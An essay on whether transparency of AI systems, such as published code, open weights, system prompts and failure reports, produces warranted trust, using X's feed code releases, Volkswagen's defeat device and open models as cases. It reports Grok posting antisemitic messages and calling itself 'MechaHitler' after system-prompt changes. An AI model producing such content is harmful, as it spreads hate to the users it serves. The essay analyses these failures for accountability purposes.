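# How transparency of AI systems supports trust: source code, open models and explanations of failures

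## What transparency and trust mean, and the argument that connects them

Transparency in artificial intelligence means making information about a system available to people outside the team that built it. One form is source review, in which a developer lets outsiders read a product's program code to find out what the product will do. A developer may also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, determine its outputs. Anyone can then download the model, which is called open-weight whether or not its training data and code are also public. After something goes wrong, the developer may publish a failure report that describes the misbehaviour, its causes and the remedy.

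Trust is a common reason for making AI systems transparent. In May 2025 xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, and said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that it hoped this would "help strengthen your trust in Grok". *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that researchers generally assumed transparency or explainability would "build trust", but their experimental results, where they had any, left it unclear when this happens.

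### The parts of an AI product

The model is only one component of what people use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed in May 2026, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

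In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules of behaviour into the code, where a patient reader can find them. In deep learning, the technique behind present-day general-purpose models, the code instead sets up a network of simple processing units. Training then runs examples through the network and, where the output is wrong, adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called weights. The code in the finished product loads the weights, does the arithmetic and returns the result.

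A leading model is first trained on billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train it further on narrower material, or reward it for outputs that people prefer. Before a user types anything, the model receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Many products add tools such as web search. The serving software combines the user's request with the system prompt and any search results, runs the model and may filter its output.

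Two episodes with Grok illustrate how much these outer parts can matter. xAI blamed Grok's statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa on an unauthorised edit to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). In July, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had searched the web, picked up a viral meme and called itself "MechaHitler" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company changed the prompt in response. If xAI's accounts are right, someone who had only the model's weights would not have seen either cause.

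| Part of the product | Source review | Open-weight release | Failure report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes, as far as the developer opens it | Usually only what is needed to run the model | A description, if a code fault played a part |
| Weights | No; the code loads them from separate files | Yes | No |
| Training data | Scripts that collect and filter the data, but not the data | Only if the developer publishes them as well | A description, if the developer blames the data |
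| System prompt | Only if it sits among the code files | No | Sometimes, in whole or in part |
| Tools and serving software | The developer's own, but not outside services or the results they return | No; whoever runs the model supplies these | A description, if the developer blames them |

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system when its failure would cause some loss. Reliance is the act of depending on it, as when a physician accepts a diagnostic program's prediction. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and point out that other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. Operators may trust a machine and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

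Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Lee and See call the first misuse and the second disuse. Following a system's output when it is wrong is also called overreliance.

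Lee and See use three measures to judge whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do overall. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions separately rather than trusting the whole machine equally.

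Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition about causes. They treat all trust in AI as trust that a model will keep to some "contract", meaning a stated expectation such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness is what caused it. (They reserve the word "reliance" for objects to which people attribute no intentions, such as a stool. Lee and See's usage is the more convenient one for asking what people do.)

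Under the causal condition, trust can be unwarranted even when a model performs well. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface is attractive. The model may also be excellent, since a large budget often pays for both, but the user's trust would stay the same if the model's accuracy collapsed. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Distrust can be warranted by the same test, and it is the desirable outcome when a system is poor at a task, so a disclosure should not be judged by how much it increases trust.

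People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of how students and university staff perceive chatbots, notes that these cues include interface design as well as facts about training data or outputs. Published code, weights and failure reports are additional cues, which users weigh alongside everything else they notice.

### Explainability and accountability are different things

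Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a system's outputs in terms a person can follow. A system can have either explainability or transparency without the other. A bank may tell an applicant why its model refused a loan while keeping the model secret, and a developer may publish all of a model's weights even though no one can interpret them.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, a critique of the European Union's draft AI Act, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) distinguish disclosure from explanation by who controls the content. Disclosure gives outsiders the material itself, so they can draw their own conclusions. When a provider explains instead, it chooses what to include and how to present it, and the audience has no independent way to check the account. They argue that lawmakers who accept explanation in place of disclosure let providers keep their systems closed. By this distinction,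 source review and open weights are disclosure, whereas a failure report is mostly explanation, however candid, because the developer writes it.

Accountability also requires that some body, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can question those responsible, demand justification and impose consequences. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows what happens when information is missing. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background, and officials told families who contested the results that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Busuioc and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

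Others doubt that disclosure is worth much. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on American public-records law, describes the view that disclosure mandates are naive because machine-learning systems are too complex for the public to understand. It also reports that the debate on government algorithms has shifted from releasing source code and data towards accountability and a right to an explanation. The essay itself argues for disclosure by the vendors who supply government. Busuioc and colleagues offer the best reply to the sceptics, which is that citizens need not read the material themselves, because journalists, academics and campaign groups can examine it and raise the alarm.

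### From transparency to trust in four premises

A disclosure can serve accountability without helping anyone decide whether to accept an output. For transparency to produce warranted trust, four things have to be true:

1. The disclosed material settles how the system behaves.
2. It describes the system actually in use.
3. A reader can predict from it when the system will fail.
4. People adjust their reliance to match.

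When trust is warranted, people depend on the system where it is reliable and hold back where it is not, and they do so because of what the system is like. According to Lee and See, people base trust on what automation does, how it works and why it was built, and they can estimate what it does from an understanding of how it works. Source review is the most direct use of that inference. A long record of correct answers on realistic cases can also warrant trust, even if the system stays closed.

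If two copies of a product match in everything disclosed but behave differently, then the disclosed material does not determine how the product behaves. This could happen if only the code is disclosed and the two copies use different weights. The material may still be relevant in the sense used by *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), which requires only that a cue reflect the system's underlying trustworthiness. Readers can then learn something from the material, but have to find out the rest by other means.

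The claim that the disclosed material describes the system in use can become false when the system changes. It is false whenever the disclosed and running versions differ in a way that affects outputs. If xAI had already been publishing Grok's prompt, a copy from 13 May 2025 would not have described the system that answered users the next day.

Testing whether disclosure helps people predict a system's errors requires an experiment. One group sees the disclosed material, another sees nothing, and both predict where the system will go wrong on some new inputs. If the first group does no better, the premise fails for those readers and that material. A related measure, simulatability, is how well an observer can predict a system's output on a new or changed input. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA,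 recommends prediction tasks of this sort for studying how people understand AI. Jacovi and colleagues accept simulatability as a proxy but warn against relying on it alone. Some expectations, such as privacy, do not show up in single outputs. Predicting an output also differs from predicting an error, because a user may foresee exactly what a system will answer without knowing that the answer is wrong.

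The last premise fails if readers can predict the errors but accept the same outputs anyway. It also fails if disclosure makes them rely more, or less, on good and bad outputs alike. The premise is about people, so studying the system cannot establish it. There is little evidence on it so far. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, still lists how perceived trustworthiness turns into trust and then into behaviour as a question for future research.

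*Trust in AI* (2024), another review, makes a closely related argument. It sets out four conditions for judging a system accurately: the cues must be relevant and available, and the user must notice them and interpret them correctly. None of these conditions concerns the version in use, and they cover only the user's judgement, not any action that follows.

### A system that is right 90% of the time

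Suppose an adviser on a tax helpline can put questions to an AI system. The system answers 98% of routine questions correctly, but only 58% of questions that depend on a recent change in the law. Four in five questions are routine, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

The figures are invented, but current AI systems do perform unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

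Out of 1,000 questions, the system gets 100 wrong, made up of 84 of the 200 about recent changes and 16 of the 800 routine ones. An adviser working unaided would get 80% of either kind right, and she cannot spot a wrong answer by looking at it. If she knows only that the system is 90% accurate overall, she does best to accept all its answers, and 900 callers get the right answer. If she knew the accuracy for each kind of question, she would accept the routine answers and work out the rest herself, and 944 callers (784 + 160) would get the right answer.

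A more expert colleague, who is right 95% of the time unaided, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. Since 90 is less than 95, she ignores the system and gets 950 questions right. If she had known the system's separate accuracy rates for routine and hard questions, she would have used it for the routine ones and got 784 + 190 = 974 right. The average therefore leads the first adviser into overreliance on the hard questions and the second into disuse on the routine ones. Both advisers' trust is perfectly calibrated to the system as a whole but lacks functional specificity.

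The average also depends on the mix of questions. On a helpline where half the calls concern recent changes, the same system is right 78% of the time, and the first adviser would do better to switch it off than to accept all its answers.

Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance. A user can still reasonably trust it on particular cases if an explanation reveals that its errors cluster, for instance that a credit-scoring model does better on some sub-populations than others. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness requires the user to have access to the patterns that separate correct cases from incorrect ones, and is not really trust in the model's general performance.

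A useful disclosure would have to give the adviser the two rates and also a way to tell, before she accepts an answer, which kind of question she is dealing with. The second is harder to provide, and she will still make mistakes, since callers rarely mention that the law has changed. Suppose she sorts a fraction *p* of each kind correctly, and that her sorting mistakes are unrelated to whether she or the system would get the question right. Her expected score is 800 × (0.98*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*)) on the routine questions and 200 × (0.80*p* + 0.58(1 − *p*)) on the others, for a total of 756 + 188*p*. This exceeds 900, the score for accepting everything, only when *p* is above about 0.77. If she sorts three questions in four correctly, she gets 897, slightly less than if she had never heard about the two kinds and had accepted every answer. Experiments are needed to show how well real users learn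 such an error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

None of this requires her to know why the system fails on recent law or to see its code. With two error rates and a workable rule for sorting questions, she can predict where the system is likely to fail, though not what it will answer to any one caller. If she had only a complete copy of the weights, she would have to run the model on a large set of questions with known answers, and think to separate those about recent changes in the law from the rest, to get the same figures.

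## What reading the source code reveals

The first premise, that disclosed material settles how a system behaves, is most likely to hold for conventional software, because programmers wrote the rules down. The same program with the same inputs in the same environment will do the same thing. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) accept that code exactly describes what a computer does when it runs that code, but argue that disclosing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. Code can determine a program's behaviour even when nobody can work out that behaviour by reading it.

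### Reading a program and running it

Computer scientists examine programs in two ways. They use static analysis to study the code without running it. They use dynamic testing to run the program and observe its output, either on inputs from ordinary use or on inputs they choose.

Static analysis can reveal what data a program takes in, what kinds of output it can produce and where it treats inputs differently. If a loan program contains the instruction "if income is below 20,000, refuse", a reader learns the threshold and that everyone below it is refused. Sometimes an analyst can also establish an invariant, a fact that holds for every input, such as that the program never uses the applicant's gender.

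But much of what determines a program's behaviour may lie outside its text. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that draws random samples using the time of day as a starting value, so the same code picks a different sample each time. Most programs also depend on software that other people wrote, and a single line can do something radically different after that software is updated. Programmers can also deliberately hide what their code does. The Underhanded C Contest invites entrants to write code that secretly miscounts votes or skims money from transactions but looks innocent to another programmer.

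Dynamic testing avoids some of these problems but covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that takes a form with 60 yes-or-no questions. The form can be filled in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 1.15 billion billion, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 36 million years. Even if the analyst tries a million forms and the program handles every one correctly, she cannot be certain that it will handle the next one correctly.

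Reading the code and testing the program work better together. If the code shows that only four of the 60 answers affect the decision, then 16 tests cover every case, as long as nothing except the form influences the result. Kroll and colleagues use the term white-box testing for tests designed with knowledge of a program's internals. They point out that a white-box tester can run every test an outsider can, and can also see which ones are worth running. Source code can therefore be useful even to someone who can't work out the program's behaviour just by reading it.

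### Rice's theorem

Better tools would make review easier, but there is a limit that no tool can pass. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about what programs do. Take any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has that property. (The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself. Any word processor can check whether a program contains the word "gender".)

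The proof fits into a few lines. Imagine that a company sells a checker called `ever_refuses`, which reads any loan program and always works out whether that program would ever refuse an applicant. A programmer who owns the checker could then write this:

```
def contrary(applicant):
    if ever_refuses(contrary):
        return "approve"
    else:
        return "refuse"
```

The program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. It approves everyone if the checker returns "yes, it sometimes refuses", and refuses everyone if the checker returns "no". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. The same argument works for other properties if the programmer replaces "approve" with a program that lacks the property and "refuse" with one that has it.

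Nobody writes lending software to spite a checker, but a program does not have to refer to itself to be unreadable in this sense:

```
def lend(applicant):
    n = 4
    while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
        n = n + 2
    return "refuse"
```

This program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and refuses the applicant if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. If there is no such number, it runs forever and the applicant never gets a reply. Every line of the code is clear, but to know whether the program ever refuses anyone, a reader would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and went unsolved for more than two centuries.

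The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, anybody can prove that a program consisting only of the income rule above refuses an applicant who earns 15,000. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A real computer has a finite memory, so in principle one could check every state it might enter, but all but the smallest programs have far too many states to check.

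Programmers can also write code in a way that makes it feasible to prove what it does. They state precisely what the program should do and supply a proof that it will do so on every input, and a computer checks the proof. Some programming languages make whole classes of mistake impossible, and the aviation industry uses related techniques to ensure that guidance software never crashes. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should build in the properties they will later have to demonstrate, because inspection after the fact may fail. They also propose using cryptographic commitments to show that an agency used the rule it announced, with the US visa lottery as their example. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. People can still disagree about whether the specification is lawful or fair, particularly because legislators often leave laws vague on purpose.

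### Volkswagen, a DNA program and Heartbleed

In practice, reviewers only need a method that works on the program they are reviewing, not on every program, and sometimes they have one.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", which weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving but not during official tests. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, shows how the engine software recognised a test.

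Regulators test a car on rollers while it follows a published speed profile. Volkswagen's software treated the car as possibly under test until it had ruled out every profile it stored, several of which closely matched official test cycles. To do this, it compared the distance the car had travelled over time with each profile. From 2009, it also checked the steering wheel for some profiles. A car on rollers doesn't need to turn, so the software ruled out those profiles if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from neutral for over a second. Once no profiles remained, the engine switched to the settings for normal driving. The design documents call this logic the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which doesn't indicate its purpose.

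Official tests could hardly have exposed the device, since the car behaved properly during them, but analyzing the software could reveal it. Contag and colleagues built a tool to search other engine software for the same logic and found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 copies spanning eight years. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, and believe they were the first to identify it publicly.

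The researchers had several advantages that an ordinary reader of disclosed code would not. They began after the accusations had been made, so they knew roughly what to look for. Domke, one of the team, started reading engine software because his own Volkswagen was among the cars implicated. In the Fiat case, too, road tests had already raised suspicions. The team had only machine code, the form a computer executes, but could interpret it with the help of Bosch's design documents, which car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading online. Even so, the investigation took a year, according to UC San Diego, where some of them worked.

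The Volkswagen software also shows that source code alone may not reveal how a system behaves, even without machine learning. Bosch wrote the code for the engine computer, and carmakers then set numerical constants to adapt it to each model. The code compared a journey with a profile, but the constants determined which journeys counted as tests and how the engine's behaviour changed, so a reviewer needed to see both.

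A second successful review examined the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. For a sample containing several people's DNA, it calculated how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed DNA than if he had not. Prosecutors used the results in court, but for years the defence could not see the code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's laboratory to give it to the defence in one case. The expert who reviewed it, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data and that the laboratory had not disclosed this to the people relying on the results. The news organisation ProPublica went to court for the code and published it in 2017. The laboratory defended the program's accuracy.

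Dropping data might matter because such a program calculates a figure for each location on the genome and multiplies the figures together. If one location makes it ten times less likely that the suspect contributed, leaving it out makes the total in favour of the prosecution ten times higher. Adams could spot the omission by comparing the code with the laboratory's own description of its method, without having to predict everything the program would do.

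People reading the code of OpenSSL had nothing to point them to a serious flaw in it. OpenSSL is a free, open-source software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and the message's length, which the other computer used to send the message back. The code did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Researchers disclosed the flaw, which they named Heartbleed, in April 2014.

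Anyone could have found the Heartbleed bug during the two years it was in the public code. Kroll and colleagues describe it as a common programming error that got through the project's own vetting. Commercial tools designed to detect this kind of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what they recognised. Others can check a reported fault against the code, but when a reviewer finds nothing, Heartbleed is a reason to take seriously the possibility that she missed something. People who trust a program because its code is public are usually relying on reviews that found nothing, or assuming that someone has reviewed it.

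### When the rule is in the weights

With machine learning, the reader faces a more basic problem, because the decision rule comes from training and is not in the code. Kroll and colleagues therefore conclude that a reviewer can find out very little about a learned system from its source code alone.

Suppose two banks use the same lending software. It approves an applicant if *a* × income − *b* × debt is above zero, and it learns the numbers *a* and *b* from each bank's past loans. At the first bank it learns *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and at the second, where indebted customers often defaulted, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Someone with an income of 40,000 and debts of 30,000 scores 10,000 at the first bank and gets the loan, but scores −20,000 at the second and is refused. Someone who read only the code could not tell which bank would approve her.

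Publishing two more numbers would solve the problem in this case. The Volkswagen researchers could similarly look up named, documented constants. A large neural network, however, has billions of unlabeled weights.

Readers can still establish some facts from the code around a learned model, such as whether it discards certain outputs regardless of what the model predicts, or denies the model access to certain information. How useful these facts are depends on how much of the product's behaviour the surrounding code controls. The code X has published over the years shows that this share has changed.

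### X's feed, from readable rules to a trained model

X, formerly Twitter, shows users a "For You" feed of posts from accounts they follow and accounts they don't. In March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it published much of the code that selected these posts.

The 2023 system already used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The code multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results to get the post's score. X calls these numbers weights, but people chose them, so "coefficients" is less confusing. In the widely quoted version of the file, a reply counted as much as 13.5 retweets or 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 75 retweets. A report to the moderators had a coefficient of about −369, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm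 again. This time it's one model*, a later comparison of the releases.

Anyone could draw conclusions from these numbers. If a post had a 0.5% chance of leading to a reply that its author answered, it gained 0.005 × 75 = 0.375 points. A 0.1% chance that the user would report it took away 0.369, almost the whole gain. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they did not want, because negative feedback carried so much weight in the formula. The essay also warned that platforms often change such numbers, and X had already updated the file once since releasing it.

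The code also confirmed users' suspicion that paying subscribers got more exposure. NYU CSMaP, a university centre that studies social media and politics, found that a subscription could double a post's score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did.

Other parts of the release misled people. Readers seized on a label in the code, "author_is_republican", and Fortune (2023) reported observers' complaints that the published files did not show how the company used it. X then deleted the lines and described them as code for measuring how often it showed posts from particular groups. That may well be true, but outsiders could not confirm it from the files. NYU CSMaP also noted that X had withheld the model's weights, its training data, and some of the parameters and input features. X acknowledged that the repository lacked a top-level build file, which programmers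 would need to assemble the whole system. Outsiders knew how much a likely reply counted, but could not calculate the probability the model would assign to a reply to any actual post.

By 2026 X relied much more on the trained model to rank posts. PPC Land reported that on 10 January Musk promised to publish "all code used to determine what organic and advertising posts are recommended" and to repeat this every four weeks. He also said that AI alone had driven the feed since November, according to Social Media Today. The code was released on 20 January. Its introduction, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, says that the engineers have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. They replaced these with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, which uses a person's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how they will respond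 to each new post.

The January release included the scoring formula and a list of 15 actions that went into it, but no coefficients. For example, the technical documentation that Mintlify hosts shows a line that gives extra credit for watching a video. The code drops that credit to zero in some cases so that short loops do not score too highly. The size of the credit appears only as a name, `VQV_WEIGHT`, whose value is somewhere else.

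Without the values, a reader cannot even put two posts in order. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another post a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. The first ranks higher only if a reply is worth less than five likes. The introduction to the code does state that blocks, mutes and reports count against a post.

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
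|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficients in the formula | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weights of the ranking model | No | No | Only for a miniature model | Unclear; outside researchers trained their own copy |
| Other notable gaps | Training data, some parameters and input features | Advertising and the service that classifies posts | A shared helper module; the prompts used to classify posts | Systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking |

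Researchers were unimpressed with the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. He objected that such releases give people the impression that they could use them for auditing or oversight. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI also noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Grok's role in ranking posts remained unclear.

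In May xAI released much more, including a miniature model that, according to the updated *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), lets outsiders run the ranking process from start to finish. In *xAI*, an engineer's comparison of the two releases, Bessi (2026) calls this model "a toy" and guesses that the real one is at least ten times larger in every dimension. Outsiders can still use it to check some claims about the system's structure, such as that a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch. The small model is enough for this because the property comes from the network's design, whatever its weights. But it gives almost no information about which posts X's own model favours.

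Bessi found other rules that readers can take directly from the code. A feed never ends with an advertisement, because the program removes the last item if it is one. One of the two programs for placing advertisements will not put one next to a post rated as a medium risk to the advertiser's reputation. That rating comes from elsewhere in the system, probably from a trained classifier, so a reader can be sure of the rule but cannot tell which posts it will affect.

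His article also shows that an expert can misread source code. After the January release, Bessi assumed that coefficients set by engineers were gone, but in May he found a sum over 22 actions still in use. He had also misidentified the software that passes work to the post-classification service, and at first he mistook three sources of posts for three different model designs when they were the same program with different settings. He corrected all three mistakes by reading more of the code, which is a point in favour of disclosure. Still, file names had misled him even though he was a specialist writing for other specialists.

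Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's file-by-file check of the May release, concentrates on where the trail stops. The part that assembles the feed refers 18 times to a helper module that xAI left out, so it does not compile. The code includes a step that guesses a user's gender and records how confident the guess is, but Aras could not establish what the system finally does with it. The prompts that tell Grok how to judge posts were missing as well. (He found nothing but a README file in the folder for the ranking model, whereas Bessi quotes code from it, so they may have had different copies.)

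The most common accusation against the feed is that it favours Musk and people who agree with him. If a reader searched the 2026 code and found no rule to that effect, this would be weaker evidence against the accusation than it would have been in 2023. Even then it would not have been conclusive, because the system already included a trained model. Bessi explains that the model now receives a numerical code derived from each author's identity, so it can learn that posts from a particular account do well or badly and rank them accordingly. If X's model had such a tendency, it would be in the weights, and no line of the program would need to mention the account.

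On 13 August 2026 X published much more, including the coefficients. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as a like, so a 0.1% chance that a user will copy the link counts as much as a 4% chance of a like. This release answers part of Thickstun's criticism, and people can once again see what the company has chosen to reward.

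X also let outside researchers see the code in advance. They trained and ran the ranking model themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the published code works but weak evidence about X's feed, because a model trained by somebody else has different weights unless the data and training process were the same. Antipov lists the ranking model among the things X published, but the researchers would have had less reason to train their own if X had included its production weights.

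X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports the company's reason: spammers could use the systems to avoid detection. Kroll and colleagues accept this kind of argument for tax audits and airport security. But withholding the systems means that a user whose posts have lost their audience cannot tell from the code whether or why one of the systems flagged those posts.

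Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said he wanted the public to be able to answer the question "Am I shadowbanned?", meaning whether X is quietly limiting the reach of someone's posts. A page that X began testing may help more with this than the code. It tells some users which labels X attached to their accounts and posts in the past month. Kumari describes the two as complementary because the code shows which labels can reduce a post's visibility, and the page shows whether a user has them. Neither the code nor the page explains why a classifier applied a label.

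### System prompts and Grok in July 2025

A system prompt is short, uses ordinary language and sets out how the model should behave, so it might seem to avoid these difficulties. SpaceXAI (the name xAI now uses on the code-sharing site GitHub) publishes the prompts for its Grok assistant and for the @grok account, which replies to people who mention it on X. It began publishing them after the unauthorised edit of May 2025, and within two months people had a chance to see how much a reader could learn from them.

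On 6 July 2025 xAI changed the public prompt for @grok, instructing the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July @grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that day, and many observers thought that line had caused the posts. The incident also led to the "MechaHitler" meme that Grok 4 later picked up.

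xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. It said that a change to code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model, had brought back a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. These told @grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human. According to xAI, the bot had followed them even where this meant repeating the extremist views of users in a thread.

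Someone who read the public prompt on 7 July could reasonably have expected more offensive answers because of one line in it, and a cautious user might have relied on the bot less for political questions. But the line also asked for well-substantiated claims, and praise of Hitler does not follow from it. If xAI's account is right, the instructions that caused the offensive answers reached the bot by another route and were not in the text the reader saw. Nobody outside the company can confirm this. xAI quickly deleted the public line, which suggests that the company at first suspected it, and the line may have contributed.

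If xAI had also published the old instructions, though, readers would have seen a request to match the tone of the conversation, which most people would consider harmless in a chatbot. The programming language defines what a line of conventional code does, but the effect of a line in a prompt depends on how the trained model responds to it together with the other lines and whatever users have written. Even xAI's own engineers, who had the complete prompt and the model, said they found the harmful lines by experiment, changing the instructions and rerunning the bot to see what it did.

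## What open models add

xAI's engineers could find the harmful lines by experiment because they had the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run experiments of this kind too. Meeker, in *To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period*, argues that AI can't do much good until people trust it, and that they can trust it only if it is open. She adds that a programmer can fix ordinary software with the source code alone, but needs training software, training data and a training plan to fix a model.

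Weights come much closer than source code to meeting the first premise, because they contain the decision rule that was missing from the two banks' lending software. A tester should get the same output every time if she uses the same weights, software, hardware, input and random numbers for choosing each word. But nobody can work out the rule by reading the weights, so people learn about an open model mainly by experimenting on it.

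### Four degrees of openness

Some developers offer a model only through an interface, such as a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send the model requests. Others publish the weights, sometimes with the training code, and a few also publish the training data. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an API was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, and few developers shared their training code.

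People often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. As a compromise, the developer doesn't have to release all the data, because it may have no right to share some of it.

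Few well-known models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. DailyAI's *The rise of 'open source' AI models* (2024) described an earlier study in which Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld graded more than 30 models. They classed Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as only "open weight", and cited BloomZ, from an international research collaboration, as fully open. More recent fully open models include OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus.

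| What outsiders receive | Example | Checks this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| An interface | OpenAI's o3 | Sending inputs and studying outputs, within the provider's limits |
| Weights | Alibaba's Qwen 3 | Unlimited tests of a fixed copy; control over the exact text the model receives; reading and altering activations; further training |
| Weights and training code | IBM's Granite 3.3 | Examining the training method and repeating it on other data |
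| Weights, training code and data | OLMo, Apertus | Looking for test questions in the training data; tracing outputs to training text; retraining with some data left out |

Unlimited testing matters most for rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in reply to one in 1,000 of the medical questions people ask it. A tester who tries 3,000 such questions at random has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of missing the fault. For a fault that appears once in a million questions, she needs about three million questions to get the same odds. If she tests through an API, the provider can cap her requests, close her account or replace the model before she finishes. If she downloads the model, only her computing budget limits how many questions she can try.

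A researcher can read an open model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and look for patterns that accompany particular topics or false statements. She can change the activations and see how the output changes. She can also train the model further, for instance to find out how easily someone could remove its refusals to help with crime.

If the training data is public, a user can look for the origin of an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute released in 2025, searches the trillions of words and word fragments in OLMo's training text for passages that match part of an output word for word. It displays the matching documents within seconds. Someone who notices a wrong date in an answer may find a web page with the same wrong date. The tool's developers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output, and a model can also draw on documents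 it does not quote.

Researchers could prove the cause by retraining the model without the document and asking again, but they can rarely afford to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's own estimate that a model with only 8 billion weights cost it $10 million, including $2 million for the last run of the main training stage and $2 million for the stages after it.

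### What the Transparency Index measures

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) awards each company one point for every piece of information it discloses from a list of 100. In 2025 Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. Changes to the scoring may explain part of the fall, because the researchers revised the list and made the criteria for several items stricter. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

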